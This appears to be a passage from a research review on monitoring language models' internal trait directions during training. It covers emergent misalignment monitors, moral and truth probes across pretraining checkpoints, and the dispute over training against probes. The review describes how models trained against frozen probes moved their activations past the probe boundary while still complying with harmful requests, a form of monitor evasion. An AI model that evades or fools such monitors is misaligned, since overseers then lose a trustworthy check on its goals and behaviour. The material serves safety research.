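Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, make this kind of reading possible. They are the trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced through pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can extract one from only a written description of the trait. Researchers can then track whether fine-tuning moves a model along that direction.

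*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on incorrect answers in four subject areas. On neutral questions, their activations moved most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and the shift was larger the more wrong the training answers were. The same three traits also stood out when the researchers ran the training texts through the original model, so in this case a developer could have noticed the problem before training began.

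The most thorough test of such readings during training concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they extracted directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They kept these directions frozen. Every 10 training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations and recorded

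shift in trait t = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · dₜ

where dₜ is the direction for the trait. A second program, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, turned the seven shifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if the real rate was above 6 per cent, and tested the monitor on three new datasets with 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

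| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total change in the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 37 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered. The monitor also passed a control test in which the researchers fine-tuned each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama, the harmless training moved the traits 72 per cent as far as the dangerous training, but the monitor flagged only 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints across the whole test.

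The monitor did much worse as an early warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6 per cent line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead time was zero. Readings were taken only every 10 steps, so a lead shorter than that could not be detected, and all five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. Even so, Nghiem and colleagues present the monitor mainly as a way to decide, with little compute, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

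The monitor also needs calibration data from similar dangerous runs. When nearly all the clearly dangerous runs were removed from that data, it missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint without recalibration and 16 per cent after recalibration on that model. It failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, because it measures change from the starting point. A developer who begins monitoring after pretraining would have the same problem with any unwanted trait that pretraining had already produced.

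### Studies that begin at step 0

Some studies track related properties through pretraining, but always properties of a text that the model represents. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. This comes closest to the original scheme. The first probe distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman". It began to work at step 1,000, but it could succeed by recognising morally loaded words.

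A harder probe used pairs of sentences in which the moral difference depends on the whole sentence. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" her younger brother or to "humiliate" him. To check that the probe wasn't just learning particular words, Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. The harder probe began to work at about step 5,000 (4,000 to 7,000 across four random seeds). The first sign of a moral concept was therefore mostly vocabulary, and the first sign of deception is likely to be too.

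The easier probe's accuracy reached about 95 per cent by step 4,000 and then hardly changed. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured fragility, the amount of random noise needed to bring a probe's accuracy below 60 per cent. Fragility kept changing after accuracy levelled off, but much of the change reflected the growing size of the activations. Fragility was more informative within a layer. Fine-tuning on bare moral statements and on moral stories gave the same probe accuracy, but the representation was easier to disrupt with noise after fine-tuning on the statements.

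*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) applies a probe for true and false contexts across Pythia-6.9B's training checkpoints. The signal builds gradually from layer to layer.

Persona directions raise a similar difficulty. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found them after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. An ordinary model has a direction for evil almost as soon as it can write, so finding one doesn't show that anything is wrong. Developers would have to check whether the model's activations shift along that direction when nobody has asked for an evil character, as Nghiem and colleagues did during fine-tuning.

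Moskvoretskii and colleagues also followed the directions through OLMo-3's later training. Fine-tuning on example answers weakened only steering towards impoliteness, and training on preferences between answers weakened steering towards evil and sycophancy. Early directions still had an effect on the finished OLMo-3. In a second model, Apertus-8B, early directions for evil had almost no effect on the chat version, so a probe built on an early direction may stop working after further training. Neither series of readings starts at step 0.

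### What changes when readings influence training

Developers can use a probe's readings in three ways. They can monitor the readings without intervening, which leaves the network as it would have been. They can stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint when the probe flags a problem. Or they can add the probe's score to the loss, so that every training step pushes the network towards a better reading.

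Stopping and rewinding training when a probe raises an alarm already selects to some extent for models that the probe misses. Suppose 20 per cent of training runs would end with a hidden unwanted goal, and a probe catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. If a developer discards every flagged run, the share of bad runs among those kept falls from 20 to about 5 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the probe can't find the remaining bad runs, since they have all passed it. A developer who repeatedly changes the data until the probe raises no alarm adds more selection of the same kind.

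Putting the probe in the loss applies far more, because gradient descent can use its exact score at every step. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes experiments that do this when fine-tuning finished models. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B. With a single probe, the loss for one token was

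loss = max(0, 1 + z) + β × (change in behaviour on ordinary tasks)

where z = w·a + b is the probe's score before the sigmoid and is positive for harmful or dishonest text. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and one at −1 or lower adds nothing. The second term discourages the model from losing its other abilities.

With frozen probes, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe design. The activations had moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary without a matching change in behaviour.

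When the probes were updated continuously, their boundary kept up with the representation, and harmful compliance fell substantially. On 100 MASK prompts, Qwen's honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several at once. Its scores on general tests stayed about the same.

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to see whether the properties were still readable.

| AUROC of a newly fitted probe | Before | After training against one linear probe | After training against 16 nonlinear probes |
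|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

This is encouraging, but the main test used ready-made honest and dishonest texts. It shows that the trained model still distinguishes them internally, but not that a probe would catch the lies the model still tells, which may be the ones that training against probes failed to remove.

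A probe also gives no information about what a good answer looks like. The models trained against harmfulness almost never refused outright. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The honesty training didn't have this side effect, and Qwen began to challenge false claims in the prompts.

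Steering a model away from an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can backfire. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a bad persona while fine-tuning it on harmful medical text. Misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 51 per cent, though this result comes from a single random seed. One explanation is that the training data still rewarded the persona, so the model learned it more strongly, which offset the steering. Chen and colleagues proposed the opposite method, which adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that there is less pressure on the model to learn it, and removes it afterwards.

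### The dispute over training on internals

Many people in AI safety think that developers shouldn't train on interpretability signals at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called doing so "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. The critics' main argument is that a probe is valuable as an independent test. If developers train only on a model's behaviour, they can check its internals afterwards to see whether the good behaviour is genuine. If they also train on the internals and the bad readings disappear, they can't tell whether the model improved or its representation became harder to read. Critics also worry that companies may adopt a method that seems to work before anyone has shown that it leaves other detectors intact.

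The interpretability company Goodfire takes the other side in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which proposes using interpretability to choose what a model learns from each piece of data. Its example is a set of arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech. A sparse autoencoder can split the resulting gradient into parts for mathematics and parts for pirate speech, and the developer would keep only the mathematics. Deleting the pirate direction doesn't work, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't oppose the training signal, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop".

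Goodfire used a probe's score as a reward in its work on hallucinations, but took the activations from a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained can change those activations only by writing different text, which removes the easiest way to fool the probe. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe still worked on the trained model. To keep an independent test, it suggests training with tools that need little compute and auditing with different ones that need more. It concedes that most current tools share assumptions about how networks store information, so one kind of change could make several fail at once, and it lists the drift of features during training as an unsolved problem.

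Neel Nanda argued in February 2026 that this research is reasonable and that its risks are an empirical question. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and it isn't obvious that a proxy based on internals must be worse than one based on outputs. Nanda expects the outcome to depend on what else the training rewards. If a model can do a task well only by behaving badly, gradient descent strongly favours changes that evade the probe. If good and bad behaviour work equally well, a fairly weak signal may be enough to steer the model towards good behaviour.

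Nanda was more worried about probes that developers keep retraining, since these might eventually produce a model that no probe can read. He thought developers who used a frozen probe could probably fit a new one afterwards. The September experiments support his guess about frozen probes but not, so far, his guess about retrained ones, because the properties stayed readable even when updated probes changed the models' behaviour. However, those were short fine-tuning runs with no reward for lying and a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point. They don't settle the critics' main concern, which is long reinforcement learning that rewards deception.

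### What developers do

Public evidence of probes in use mostly concerns finished models. Google's probes for cyberattack requests, described earlier, are meant to detect misuse by the user, not the model's own goals. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview extends earlier work on internal representations of emotions such as desperation, which can influence how a model misbehaves. This is closer to probing for deception and unwanted goals, though the Gemma results are a reason to check that such readings reflect more than the scenario. In February 2026, Nanda described the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards as experimental, said that safety decisions didn't yet depend on it, and knew of no lie detector he would trust.

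Nanda also doubted that developers would soon add probes to frontier training, because changing such large and delicate software takes a lot of work. Others in the same discussion thought it would take an engineer a few days. Running probes on saved checkpoints is easier still, since it doesn't require changing the training software. None of these public examples describes a developer tracking a deception probe through a whole training run, let alone from step 0.
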